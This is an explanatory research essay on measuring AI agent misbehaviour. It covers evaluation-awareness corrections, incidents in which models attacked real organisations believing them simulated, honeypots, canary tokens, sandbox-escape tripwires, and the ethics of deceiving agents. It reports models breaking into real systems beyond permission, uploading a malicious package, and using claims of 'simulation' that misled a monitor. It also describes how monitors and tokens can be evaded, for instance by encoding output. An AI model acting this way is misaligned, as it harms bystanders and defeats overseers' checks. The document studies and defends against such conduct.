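Removing the remaining 10% of awareness would add another 0.5 points, bringing the rate to 6%. This version also works when agents leave some suspicion unstated, as long as the evaluator misses the same share of it in both halves. If the evaluator can see only half of the aware runs, awareness appears to fall from 20% to 5%. The apparent effect doubles to 10 points, but only half as much visible awareness remains to be removed, so the result is again 6%.

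The method requires that the added details affect behaviour only by changing the agent's suspicions, so a more realistic password file must not also be a more valuable one. Extending the line to zero awareness also assumes that the agents that were hardest to convince would respond like the rest.

The correction can be applied to peralice's result for Fable 5.2, using an invented figure for how often the model already suspected a test without the added line. If it did so in 40% of those runs, and then cheated at the same 7% rate as with the line, its cheating rate in the remaining runs was (34% − 0.4 × 7%) / 0.6, or 52%. That is close to Fable 5.1's rate, so an apparent improvement between two models could consist entirely of better test detection.

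### When an agent mistakes the real world for a test

The correction assumes that an agent at work knows its work is real. Three break-ins at real organisations cast doubt on that. Anthropic found them in July 2026 when it reviewed 141,006 hacking-test runs. In each case, the models were working on a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a player must break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. Their instructions wrongly described the environment as a simulation with no internet access.

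#### Mythos 5 and the Python package

Claude Mythos 5 found a document that told employees of a fictional company to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the company to install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and thought it needed a phone number to get the email address. It tried to get money for a phone number, failed, and eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's database.

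Early in the run, the model wrote that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the setting was staged, because it did not recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates and because the date was 2026. When security scanners began installing the package, it assumed they were scripted characters in the exercise.

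In July, Anthropic accepted this reasoning largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulations. In a September reassessment, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It also applied all four methods to the Mythos 5 run, and the results differed greatly.

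| Method | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Its reasoning during the run | Called the evidence simulated at 72% of actions, and clearly real at 1% |
| The same evidence, shown piece by piece to fresh copies of the model | Judged real in 79% of cases |
| Direct questions about real-world effects | Up to 88% of answers acknowledged them soon after it chose the plan, and almost none when it published the package |
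| Activations | A "real" signal at 19% of the actions where it called its surroundings simulated |
| Added evidence that the internet was real | Said that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but attacked about as often |

The fresh copies show that the model could recognise a real system. Its judgement got worse as it became more committed to the plan, even though it was collecting more evidence. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. The activations are weaker evidence, and Anthropic treats them as inconclusive on their own.

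In the replays, the model's doubts had little effect on what it did. In one, it wrote that the registry looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". It gave up the original upload only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

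So a statement such as "this is a simulation" can't always be taken as a sincere report of suspicion. Stated suspicion gives a lower bound on awareness in tests, because agents don't always write their suspicions down. But an agent can also claim more certainty than its evidence supports when the claim lets it carry on. This can mislead anyone who relies on written reasoning. When one of the company's automated monitors could read the model's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the actions in this run, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

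#### The other incidents

An unreleased research model lost access to its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours. It wrote at great length about whether the internet it could reach was real, ran experiments, and decided it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet. It then broke into a company's system. Later it recognised that the company was real and stopped.

The model may have stopped by luck, though in July this looked like evidence that newer models were more careful. In its reassessment, Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Realism did affect the model's behaviour. It never backed off when researchers changed the company's name to an invented one, and it always did when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real.

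When asked directly, Opus 4.7 said its target was a real company 89% of the time, but it also claimed to have authorisation 75% of the time. Researchers added a domain registration record showing that the business was years old, which had no effect. The model acted against the target in 67% of replays with the record and 69% without it. A banner forbidding access reduced the figure to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless reading. A firm note from the user reduced it to zero. The model's mistake was about permission, so making the test more realistic would not have changed its behaviour.

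A fourth incident, in transcripts that the July review had missed, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried to abandon the task seven more times during the run, and in the meantime broke into a stranger's machine. It never called its surroundings simulated, but in 87% of its written reasoning it treated the machines as part of the exercise.

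Anthropic now judges that the models' conduct in the three main incidents was misaligned and repeatedly showed biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It is most concerned about Mythos 5 and less concerned about the early Opus 4.6, largely because the early Opus 4.6 tried to give up. It found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. This judgement seems fairer than the one in July. False instructions explain why the models began by assuming they were in a simulation, but not why Mythos 5 ignored so much evidence that it wasn't in one.

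#### What this does to the correction

Anthropic later built a simulated hacking challenge that reproduced parts of these incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. An automated auditor was trying to provoke the models, so the absolute rates are probably inflated. In every harmful run, the model had expressed a belief that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors.

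An evaluator who removed every run in which a model expressed such a belief would find no severe harm in the rest, and might conclude that the models were safe to use. But the removed runs are the ones that best predict the incident in which Mythos 5 expressed the same belief on the real internet and did damage there.

A prediction for real work therefore has to include mistaken suspicion:

R = b · m_S + (1 − b) · m_R.

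R is the rate of harm in real sessions, and b is the share of those sessions in which the agent wrongly thinks its surroundings are fake. m_S is the rate of harm in the sessions it gets wrong, and m_R is the rate in the rest. Suppose a model never does serious harm when it thinks its surroundings are real, but does so half the time when it thinks they are fake. If it mistakes one real session in 1,000 for a fake one, it will do serious harm in one real session in 2,000.

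A test can estimate m_S, but b has to be estimated from records of real sessions, and it may not be negligible. Much of a model's training takes place in simulated environments, and Anthropic suggests that this may bias models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that it was in a simulation. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. It was in a sandbox, but this habit is dangerous in a model that can't reliably tell a sandbox from a real session.

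### Whether field honeypots escape the problem

An agent that reaches a decoy on the open internet usually has a real operator and a real task, so it has less reason to suspect an evaluation than an agent in a laboratory. But it may still suspect a trap or a simulation if the server has little on it and gives the same reply to every unusual command. Some visitors, such as Tencent's agents, are in fact being tested.

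Suspicion can make a field count too low or too high. An agent that suspects a trap may leave before it touches the bait, and the log will look the same as if it had never wanted the bait. Pasquini and colleagues cite work by Xie and colleagues, who let attacking agents skip machines they suspected of being honeypots. An operator's prompt can greatly improve an agent's ability to recognise honeypots, so the agents whose operators prepared them best will be the most likely to go uncounted. An agent that thinks the environment is fake may instead do things to the decoy that it would not do to a working server.

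Recognising a honeypot doesn't always make an agent leave. In *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026), models pointed out a possible honeypot and probed it anyway. Honeypot operators therefore can't assume that an agent that stayed was fooled.

Honeypot operators have few ways to find out what a visiting agent suspected. They can't read its reasoning or activations, and they can question it only if it is willing to talk, as some of Tencent's agents were. They can randomly vary how realistic the decoy is and compare how long agents stay and what they take. But without a separate measure of suspicion, they can't tell whether a realistic decoy convinced more agents or was more interesting to them.

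Published accounts of honeypots may make them easier for agents to recognise over time. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a similar problem with BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. Answers to such tests leak into papers, blog posts and code repositories, where models may find them. In some cases Opus 4.6 instead recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

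Palisade's honeypot is exposed in the same way. Its public paper includes the invented command cat8193 and the question about the first US president, so a model trained on the paper, or an agent that searches for the command, could identify the decoy. Agents can find published material quickly. One in Tencent's fleet replied to the offer hidden in Swarmchasers' preliminary report within three days of its publication.

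Honeypot operators can make decoys harder to recognise by changing the names and replies that identify them, and by publishing the details only after retiring them. Delaying publication makes it harder for other researchers to check the work in the meantime. Operators could also test how much publication matters by running two similar groups of decoys, describing only one publicly, and watching whether agents begin to leave that group sooner than the other.

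## Canary tokens compared with honeypots

A canary token, or honeytoken, is a single piece of fake data that raises an alert when someone uses it. A honeypot imitates a whole machine or service, but a token can sit in a real folder among real files, so an agent that finds one has less reason to suspect a trap. If the folder belongs to an organisation that runs its own agents, the organisation can also check each agent's instructions.

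### How a canary token works

Suppose that a company wants to know whether anyone is stealing cloud passwords from one of its servers.

1. The company creates a login key for Amazon's cloud that Amazon will recognise but that gives access to nothing.
2. It puts the key in one file on that server and nowhere else, and records the location.
3. Someone finds the key and tries it. Amazon logs the attempt, and a monitoring service sends the company the time, the network address and the operation that the visitor attempted.
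4. The company looks up the key in its records. There was only one copy, so the key must have come from that server.

*Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* describes other forms, including user accounts that nobody should log in to, links that nobody should open, and false entries in the list of tools available to an AI agent.

*PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on making canary tokens more realistic, points out that tokens keep working after a thief has left. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) gives an example from their own honeypots, which offered files containing canary keys for Amazon's cloud. Over six days, six rented machines took 53 keys and tried them within ten seconds on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. A machine that had never contacted the honeypots used one of the keys. The honeypots' own logs could not have revealed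 that machine, but the token connected it to the theft.

The visitor was a script that disguised its requests with up to 473 false program names in a single run, including those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's web crawlers. The alerts showed that someone had tried the keys, but hrbrmstr needed the honeypots' request logs to work out how the visitor operated. One operator was apparently behind all 53 thefts, so the number of alerts would have been a very poor estimate of the number of attackers.

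### Canary strings in benchmark files

AI researchers also use "canary" in an unrelated sense, for a long random string that people who write benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) often put in their files. Developers can then exclude any document containing the string from their training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, has such a string in its task files. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it.

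The document containing the canary string may have been a web page that quoted it, and a model may also have trained on the benchmark without memorising the string. The string is evidence about training data but not about the model's conduct, because the model did not have to take anything or break a rule to learn it.

### Reading, copying and using

An alert from a canary token can record at least three different acts.

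| Act | What sets off the alert | How it can happen innocently |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Someone opens the file, or its text enters a model's prompt | A search of every file, a backup or a virus scan |
| Copying | The token turns up in another place | Moving a folder, or saving a command's output in a log |
| Using | A service receives the credential | A security scanner checking whether exposed keys work |

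An ordinary canary key records when an agent uses it, but not when an agent reads it and leaves it alone. A researcher needs both counts to calculate the rate at which agents that read the key use it.

A decoy tool server can distinguish an agent that only requests the server's list of tools from one that calls a tool. A call also shows what the agent asked the tool to do. A request for the list may be innocent, because many agents connect automatically to every server in their configuration file.

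Tokens can also miss agents that do steal. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) considers a thief who finds m real credentials and k canaries, can't tell them apart, and picks one at random. The chance of an alert is

k / (m + k).

If a thief tries one key at random, one canary among three real keys gives a 25% chance of catching them, and nine canaries give 75%. These odds don't hold if the thief can recognise a real key, for example from a label saying what it opens. In tests with three models of secret-scanning software, *PHANTOM* found that the scanners would flag as fakes 39.1% of tokens made from templates, but only 13% of tokens tailored to an organisation.

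An agent may also behave differently if it thinks a credential could be a canary token. Tracebit, a company that provides canary tokens, quotes OpenAI's advice at a security conference that decoys slow attackers by making them doubt every credential they find. This doubt helps defenders, but it makes a low rate of theft harder for researchers to interpret, as it does with honeypots.

### Anthropic's test in weak sandboxes

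Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026), published on 3 December, combines tokens with a filter that can stop an agent. The filter relies on a feature, described in Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026), that lets a business customer's own server inspect each prompt and each tool's response before they reach Claude. Anthropic introduced the feature in August to stop customers' employees from sending out sensitive data.

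To use it with tokens, the customer puts random strings in places its agents have no legitimate reason to access. When an agent runs a command that displays one of these strings, the harness includes the output in its next request to the model. The customer's server finds the string and rejects the request before it reaches the model, and the agent gets an error.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes*, lists the places that the company suggests for tokens:

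- folders outside the part of the file system that the sandbox shares
- keys stored in Kubernetes, a system that manages containers
- the names of servers where agents should never run
- network services outside the agent's assigned scope

Canary tokens should have at least eight random characters but be short enough to stay intact when a harness truncates long output. Eight lower-case letters and digits allow about 2.8 trillion combinations, so false alarms will come mostly from legitimate contact with a token and very rarely from coincidence.

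Anthropic tested the method by replaying recorded sessions from Siren, its evaluation of sandbox escapes, and checking whether a token would have entered the model's prompt. In the original sessions, a tripwire outside each weakened sandbox had recorded whether the agent got out.

| Result | Sessions |
|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,753 |
| Escape recorded | 1,294 |
| Escape recorded, and a token would have blocked a request | 1,209 |
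| Escape recorded, but no token would have blocked a request | 85 |

The detection rate was 93%. In 11 of the 1,209 sessions, the model had already seen the secret before the block.

Detection may be harder in ordinary work. The Siren researchers built the weaknesses themselves, but a company usually doesn't know where its sandboxes are weak, so it may put its tokens in the wrong places. Agents in these sessions also escaped unusually often, in 74% of cases. The newest Claude models reached outside in only 21–32% of Siren's scenarios, so the sessions may have come mostly from older models, or the tripwire may have counted more kinds of contact.

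A replay also can't show how an agent would react to being blocked. Anthropic warns that if an agent's helpers, called subagents, fail when they read a token, the agent may try to get around the error by encoding their output, and an encoded token no longer matches the string on the list. The company's free filtering program therefore includes the token in the subagent's error message by default, so that the main agent is blocked too if it passes the message on.

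An agent could also use a credential without displaying it, by running a single command that reads the file and sends its contents directly to a server. Anthropic's documentation describes only one kind of event, which the customer's server receives once for each request to the model. The filter would therefore miss a credential that never enters a request. If that credential was a monitored canary key, the service that received it could still raise an alert.

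The false-alarm rate is separate from the 93% and depends on sessions without an escape, of which the test had 459. Even if none of these had set off a token, the true rate could be as high as 0.65%, by the 3/n rule. A company running 10,000 harmless sessions a day could then have up to 65 false alarms. Anyone who learns a token can cause more false alarms by putting it in prompts, which blocks the organisation's requests until it changes the token. A researcher who counted those blocks as escapes would be attributing an outsider's sabotage to the agent.

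### Tokens and hardening

Closing a weakness may be more useful than placing a token near it. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested this with a small mock service that held invented records. Exporting the records required a key, and a debugging page leaked the real one. There were decoys nearby, including an outdated internal interface and a backup file with a canary key.

In two sessions with these decoys, a small model running on a local computer ignored them all. It took the real key from the debugging page and exported the records in six requests. Two sessions are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an untouched token is not good evidence of restraint, because the agent may have found something better.

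Ghifiardi then moved the canary key to the debugging page and compared three versions of the service, with 20 sessions each. The agent used an even smaller model, and its instructions specified where to look for a key and where to export the records.

| Version | Debugging page | Records exported | Agent cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Leaked the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | Returned "not found" | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
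| Hardened, with a token | Gave out the canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Hardening alone stopped every export, so adding the token could not reduce exports further. The token did identify the attacking client, which hardening alone could not do. It failed in one session, where the agent read the page but presented a key that the service did not recognise. With only 20 sessions, the true rate of successful exports in either protected version could still be as high as 16%.

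The 19 detections are weak evidence of how often agents would look for a key on their own initiative, because the instructions led them straight to it. The operator had also requested the attacks. A later trial is more relevant to the study of misalignment. In that trial, several attacking agents shared the service with one that had a legitimate task. The legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debugging page, used the canary key instead of its own, and lost its access. In another trial with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the canary key and did not use it.

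Ghifiardi classes the first agent's act as a false positive because the agent was not an attacker. A researcher studying propensities might count it as a success, since the token recorded an agent using a credential nobody had assigned to it. But a small model may have confused the two keys, and nothing in the published account suggests that its instructions forbade using the second one. Security teams and misalignment researchers could therefore calculate very different false-alarm rates from the same alerts.

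### Tokens made for language models

An ordinary canary token doesn't reveal whether a person, a script or an agent took it. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents tokens that target language models. Its defences exploit weaknesses such as limited memory, biases and the way models divide text into pieces. Cloaks hide valuable items behind misleading information, honey lures agents and exposes them, and traps keep agents in loops or otherwise disable them. Most of the 15 techniques do not use prompt injection, so they may still work as models get better at resisting planted instructions.

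The accompanying *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (2025) includes a dataset of honeytokens that use Unicode. Unusual Unicode characters could help identify a visitor if language models tend to change them when copying a password and scripts do not. A service that received the changed password would then have evidence that a model had handled it.

The team protected all 11 practice machines in its tests. This success rate measures the defences as a whole, not how often the tokens distinguished agents from people. The tests also predate the current generation of models, which may have different weaknesses.

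Some newer decoys also try to stop the agent. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator access to a test system in 93% of Tracebit's runs, and in none after the company added a string it calls a context bomb. Thinkst, the company behind the widely used Canarytokens, has released tokens that work by setting off a model's own safety rules, but in *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) it says it expects real attackers to choose models without such rules. Stopping the agent also ends the observation, so a researcher may learn less about what the agent would have done.

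### Tokens among an organisation's own agents

An organisation that records its agents' sessions can use canary tokens to learn facts that a public honeypot doesn't provide. If each session has its own token, an alert identifies the session. The organisation can then read the agent's instructions, see which command touched the token, and check what the agent had read beforehand.

Suppose a company runs 20,000 sessions in a month, each with a unique string in a folder just outside the sandbox, and receives 40 alerts. From the records, the company might sort the alerts as follows.

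| What the records show | Alerts |
|---|---|
| The company's own security scan read the file | 5 |
| The operator had told the agent to search the whole machine | 22 |
| The agent was following text from a web page | 3 |
| The operator had told the agent to stay in its sandbox, and it left | 10 |

The ten sessions in the last group are 0.05% of all sessions, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.02–0.09% if the sessions are independent. All 40 alerts could look the same from outside, but the company no longer has to guess how many came from agents that were following instructions. Some of the ten agents may have misunderstood where the sandbox ended, so misalignment is not the only possible explanation for what they did.

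The figure is also closer to a deployment rate than Siren's results are, because it reflects how often agents find a way out of the company's real sandboxes. The string doesn't help with any task, so it adds little temptation. But the figure covers only escapes that touched that folder, and the company would need to test some known escapes to estimate how many the figure leaves out.

*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) uses a similar arrangement to detect prompt injection. It places fake tools and credentials among the real tools of a known agent, and checks certain inputs against a list of permitted values. An agent doing its assigned work shouldn't need the fakes, so if it uses one, this suggests that injected text has taken control. The alerts then serve as labelled examples for training a classifier. A study of propensity would need to check these labels against the transcripts, since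 an agent might also use a fake credential without any injection. *Honeypots for AI Agents* adds that a malicious add-on can make an agent probe its surroundings, which would trigger the same kind of alert. A list of each session's add-ons would help identify these cases.

A canary token alone reveals little about an agent's reasoning. It records only one moment in a session, so the transcript is needed to explain why the agent touched it. Without a transcript, the organisation may know which agent touched the token but not whether the agent understood what it was allowed to do.

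Blocking a request also prevents the researcher from seeing whether the model would have misused what it found. The newest Claude models seldom misused what they found outside Siren's sandboxes, so a count of blocked requests could greatly overstate how often they misuse what they find. A silent alert would let the researcher see what each agent did next. This would be reasonable with a fake key that opens nothing, but riskier if the agent had escaped into a place that also held real secrets.

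### Choosing between them

A canary token is better than a honeypot for finding out whether agents in a known deployment take credentials they were told to leave alone. Tokens take few enough resources to put in thousands of sessions, and the surroundings are real. They can also give early warning of an attack. In another Tracebit test, described by SecurityBrief Asia, ten models attacking a live Amazon cloud account took a critical action after 14 minutes on average, and canaries gave the defenders about eight minutes' notice.

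A honeypot is better than a canary token for studying what an agent does over many steps, particularly when nobody can obtain the agent's transcript. It can show how a visitor responds to failure and can sometimes ask it questions. Thinkst now sells a decoy web service that greets visiting agents, offers to help, and asks which systems they plan to act against next. Customers can leave a text file on a shared drive to direct agents to the service, which combines token-like bait with a honeypot. Thinkst reports that agents fell for these decoys in 100% of its own tests, across a range of models. But one agent invented the server key the service had asked for, so an answer may be false even if it shows that the visitor is a language model.

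Neither canary tokens nor honeypots can establish what a third-party agent was permitted to do. If one of the map keys that Tencent's agents found had been a canary, its owner would have learned the time and address of each attempt to use it, but nothing about the agents' instructions.

Many misaligned acts would not touch a decoy. Mythos 5, for example, used a second account to vouch for its own malicious code on GitHub, and did not need to steal a password to do so. A canary key on the test machine would have gone unused, and a honeypot elsewhere on the internet would have recorded nothing.

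## The ethics of deceiving agents and their operators

A honeypot works only if its visitor believes it is real, so setting one up means deceiving someone. Few people object when the visitor is a human intruder. When the visitor is a third-party agent, the deception also affects operators who may have given it a harmless task, bystanders whose accounts or data it handles, and possibly the agent itself. Researchers usually can't tell beforehand which operators are criminals, so the rules for a honeypot have to be fair to innocent operators too.

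### What an operator stands to lose

Logging what visitors do to a decoy intrudes very little on anyone, but extracting information from an agent is more intrusive. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that an agent's standing instructions could reveal what an attacker wants, and that in the best case a honeypot might get an agent to upload its configuration, the code of its harness or even its model's weights. All of this would be useful evidence if the agent belonged to a criminal. But if it belonged to a software company and had strayed from its task, the same files would be trade secrets, and its instructions might also contain a customer's name or a working password.

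The list of running programs that Eicher and colleagues requested from one of Tencent's agents could also have exposed secrets. Such lists often include the full command that started each program, and people sometimes type passwords into commands. The researchers relied on the agent to remove anything confidential, although they had contacted it because of doubts about how such agents behave. Asking only whether the agent's instructions mentioned keys found online would have been safer and probably more useful, because the answer would give away little and bear directly on whether the agent had disobeyed anyone.

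Bait can also spoil the operator's work. Tencent was testing how well models browse the web, so an agent that got its answer from the researchers could have earned credit for a question it hadn't solved. The researchers sent real data, but a decoy that returns invented data could do more harm, because an operator with a legitimate task might act on it.

Operators who disguise their agents can hardly object when a website hides something from those agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Staufer and colleagues in which 6 of 30 agents tried to pass for human visitors, for example by imitating the Chrome browser. Such a disguise doesn't give the website a right to the operator's passwords, though.

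### Harm to bystanders

One of the Amap keys that Tencent's agents used belonged to a company unrelated to the test. TMTPost's *为了查“公园哪个门人最多”，一批腾讯AI智能体，在高德上折腾了11天* (2026) reports that the researchers could not find out who paid for the requests made with that key. A planted key should therefore grant no access and cost nobody money.

False information posted publicly can mislead people as well as agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that attackers' agents may pick up fake public information while studying a target and carry traces of it into the attack. A customer could pick up the same information. Hidden text may also reach people. FintecDaily describes the offer to Tencent's agents as white text placed outside the visible part of the page. Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, often include such text, so a blind reader of the report may have heard the offer.

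An experiment on software can also be an experiment on people. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed changes to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, to see whether its maintainers would catch them. The university's review board judged that this was not research on human subjects. The maintainers had spent time on the changes and disagreed. In 2021, they banned contributions from the university.

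### Naming the operator in public

Swarmchasers did not tell Tencent before publishing their preliminary report, according to 钛媒体. 岳 (2026), in *研究报告称大批AI智能体“盯上”高德地图*, reported that a post by one of the researchers had 850,000 views by the day after the full report was published, a day before Tencent's public statement.

Many people would have seen only a headline. 观察者网's *腾讯云上的智能体，被曝“越狱”2600余次探测高德地图* (2026) uses the word for "jailbreak" in its title but reports no evidence that the agents broke out of Tencent's sandbox or entered Amap's internal systems. 钛媒体 adds that many outlets described an AI out of control, although the researchers had said that acting outside a task doesn't mean an AI has intentions of its own. The accusation was commercially sensitive because Amap belongs to a rival of Tencent. Yet 钛媒体 points out that the little data the agents collected had almost no commercial value,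 and some of their programs accepted pages that were 30 days old.

Publicity may also have affected the evidence. A person familiar with the matter told 岳 that the agents had done nothing abnormal and had simply looked for every possible way to finish the task. A day later, Tencent called their browsing unintended. These accounts conflict on whether the agents behaved as intended, which is the most important fact in judging misalignment, and a publicly accused company has reasons to choose its words carefully. Asking Tencent privately before the first report might have produced a more candid answer, or no answer at all.

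The attribution to Tencent turned out to be right. Other honeypot keepers may blame the wrong party, because attackers can use honeypots to frame people. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a case in which attackers fed the web domains of legitimate security companies into research honeypots, and other security teams then blocked those domains.

Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker before they tell the public, and people who run honeypots should follow a similar rule. They would copy the evidence, inform the apparent operator, wait a short time, and then publish, stating separately how confident they are that they have identified the network, the operator and the model. The operator may respond by stopping the agents, which ends the observation, but agents that are using other people's keys ought to be stopped.

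Nobody can enforce such a rule. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes Swarmchasers, a Discord chat group whose members said they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by September. A university researcher would normally have to ask whether an ethics board must review a plan to deceive people, but members of a chat group can post bait the same evening they think of it.

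### Interception and unauthorised access

The law differs between countries, and legislators wrote most of it before AI agents existed. US federal law generally lets private parties record electronic communications they take part in, unless they do so to commit a crime or another legal wrong. Some states require everyone's consent to record confidential conversations. A honeypot keeper whose server exchanges messages with an agent is normally a party to the communication. The keeper's legal position is weaker if the decoy poses as a relay, because the keeper is then recording messages between the agent and someone else.

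In the European Union, a network address can count as personal data, so a honeypot's keeper needs a lawful reason to store it. Protecting a network can be a lawful reason, but measuring the behaviour of strangers' agents is a different purpose, which the keeper would have to justify separately.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act both prohibit access to computers without authorisation. They are usually applied to the intruder, but they could also apply to the keeper. Suppose a planted note leads an agent to run a command on its operator's machine and send back the result. The operator could argue that the keeper gained access through the agent. The keeper could answer that the agent was free to run commands and decided to run this one. It isn't clear which argument a court would accept. Palisade's invented command avoids the problem because it runs only on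 the decoy.

Some honeypots run code on the visitor's machine. Measurement is a poor justification for this, since intruders often work through hijacked or rented computers, and the code may reach another victim. It may also change the behaviour the researcher wanted to observe. Mittelsteadt and colleagues list counterattacks on agents among the possible uses of honeypots. Stopping an attack in progress is a stronger reason, but the police or the company that hosts the machine should decide whether to do it. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the policy was meant for people who look for security flaws and take care to avoid harm.

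### Whether deception can wrong an agent

The usual argument that deceiving an AI agent can't wrong it is that the agent has no interests. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974) that only a being with interests can have rights, because a mere thing has no good of its own to protect. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer tied interests to the capacity to suffer or enjoy. If an agent has no such capacity, then on this view a fake password does not wrong it.

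Even if agents have interests, a false belief about a password file may not harm them much. The larger effects come later, if a developer retrains or withdraws the model because of what it did. Followers of Immanuel Kant would object that a lie is wrong because it treats another reasoner as a tool, whether or not it does any harm. That objection applies to agents only if they are reasoners with ends of their own, and nobody has shown that they are.

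*Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues for caution because there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. It recommends that companies start assessing their systems for signs of either. Someone who doubts that present agents can suffer can still accept the argument if they think the chance is too large to ignore when precautions require little effort.

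Some precautions would barely hinder honeypot research. A researcher can avoid bait that threatens an agent with deletion, unless the test is about that threat, and can stop repeating a scenario once further runs would add little. Giving up decoys altogether would greatly hinder the research. The people a dangerous agent might harm certainly have interests, and a small chance of wronging the agent doesn't outweigh a serious need to protect them.

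Another defence is that a decoy deceives only those who enter uninvited. A visitor that guesses a password to get in can't claim that anyone promised it an honest server. Christine Korsgaard offers a philosophical basis for this defence in her 1986 essay *The Right to Lie*. She discusses Kant's example of a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his victim is, and argues that one of Kant's tests permits lying to the murderer because he is relying on a deception himself.

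This defence works well for a locked server and a human burglar. It doesn't cover the offer to Tencent's agents, which sat on a web page that anyone was welcome to read, or a fake tool placed among an agent's real ones. It also may not hold for agents that do break in. A burglar loses the right to complain by choosing to trespass, but an agent may have come because its operator sent it or because a web page misled it. If the agent isn't responsible for the visit, it hasn't lost that right.

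### Whether agents will believe later offers

Deception may do harm even if it wrongs no agent. In the 2025 LessWrong post *Making deals with early schemers*, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose offering misaligned AI systems something they want in return for cooperation. Such a deal can work only if the AI believes people will honor it. An AI that has received many false offers, or has been trained on accounts of them, has good reason to treat a genuine one as another test.

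In *Being honest with AIs*, another LessWrong post from 2025, Lukas Finnveden argues that AI companies should adopt policies on when they will be honest with their models. A company could, for instance, reserve a channel or phrase for statements it guarantees are true, and deceive its models only elsewhere. The company would have to keep this guarantee strictly, because a single lie would make it useless.

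Anthropic made a limited commitment of this sort in January 2026, when it published a constitution for Claude describing the character and values it wants the model to have. The constitution says that Anthropic cares about being honest with Claude but has to balance this against other needs, such as testing behaviour in artificial scenarios when a real test would be dangerous or impractical. It also says that Anthropic hopes to find ways for Claude to trust the company when it counts.

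It is hard to test models for misalignment without deceiving them. Testers cannot safely give a model a real chance to steal its own weights, and if they tell it the weights are fake, the test no longer shows what it would do with real ones. Fable 5.2, for example, cheated far less when its prompt mentioned the benchmark. A promise never to deceive models would therefore rule out tests that people need before they can trust the models.

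Field honeypots add a further difficulty because anyone can set one. A developer can keep its own promises but can't stop strangers from making false offers, and models may learn from both. Swarmchasers' bait offered help to agents in difficulty, as an honest offer might. But the internet was full of false offers long before anyone set traps for agents, and an agent that distrusts unsigned messages from strangers is safer for its operator. A few research decoys probably add little harm as long as none is presented as coming from a developer. A forged message from Anthropic or OpenAI would damage trust in messages from developers, the one kind of channel these proposals depend on.

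### When bait creates the act

Courts have faced a similar problem with police stings. In 1992 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Keith Jacobson, who had ordered illegal material by post after government agents had spent 26 months writing to him in the name of invented organisations. The court held that the prosecution had to prove he was disposed to commit the crime before the government first approached him. In *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords looked mainly at the police's conduct, and asked whether they had done more than offer an unexceptional opportunity to commit a crime.

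Honeypot keepers can rarely meet the American standard, because they know nothing about the agent's earlier conduct. Stoll was an exception, since his team wrote the false missile-defence files after watching the intruder search for words such as "nuclear", so the bait did not create the interest. Most keepers will have to rely on something like the English standard and ask whether agents meet the same opportunity anyway. A fake key in public code easily passes this test, because real keys often appear there. An advertisement promising to help AI systems escape from their owners fails it, and an agent that answers may be continuing what looks like a story.

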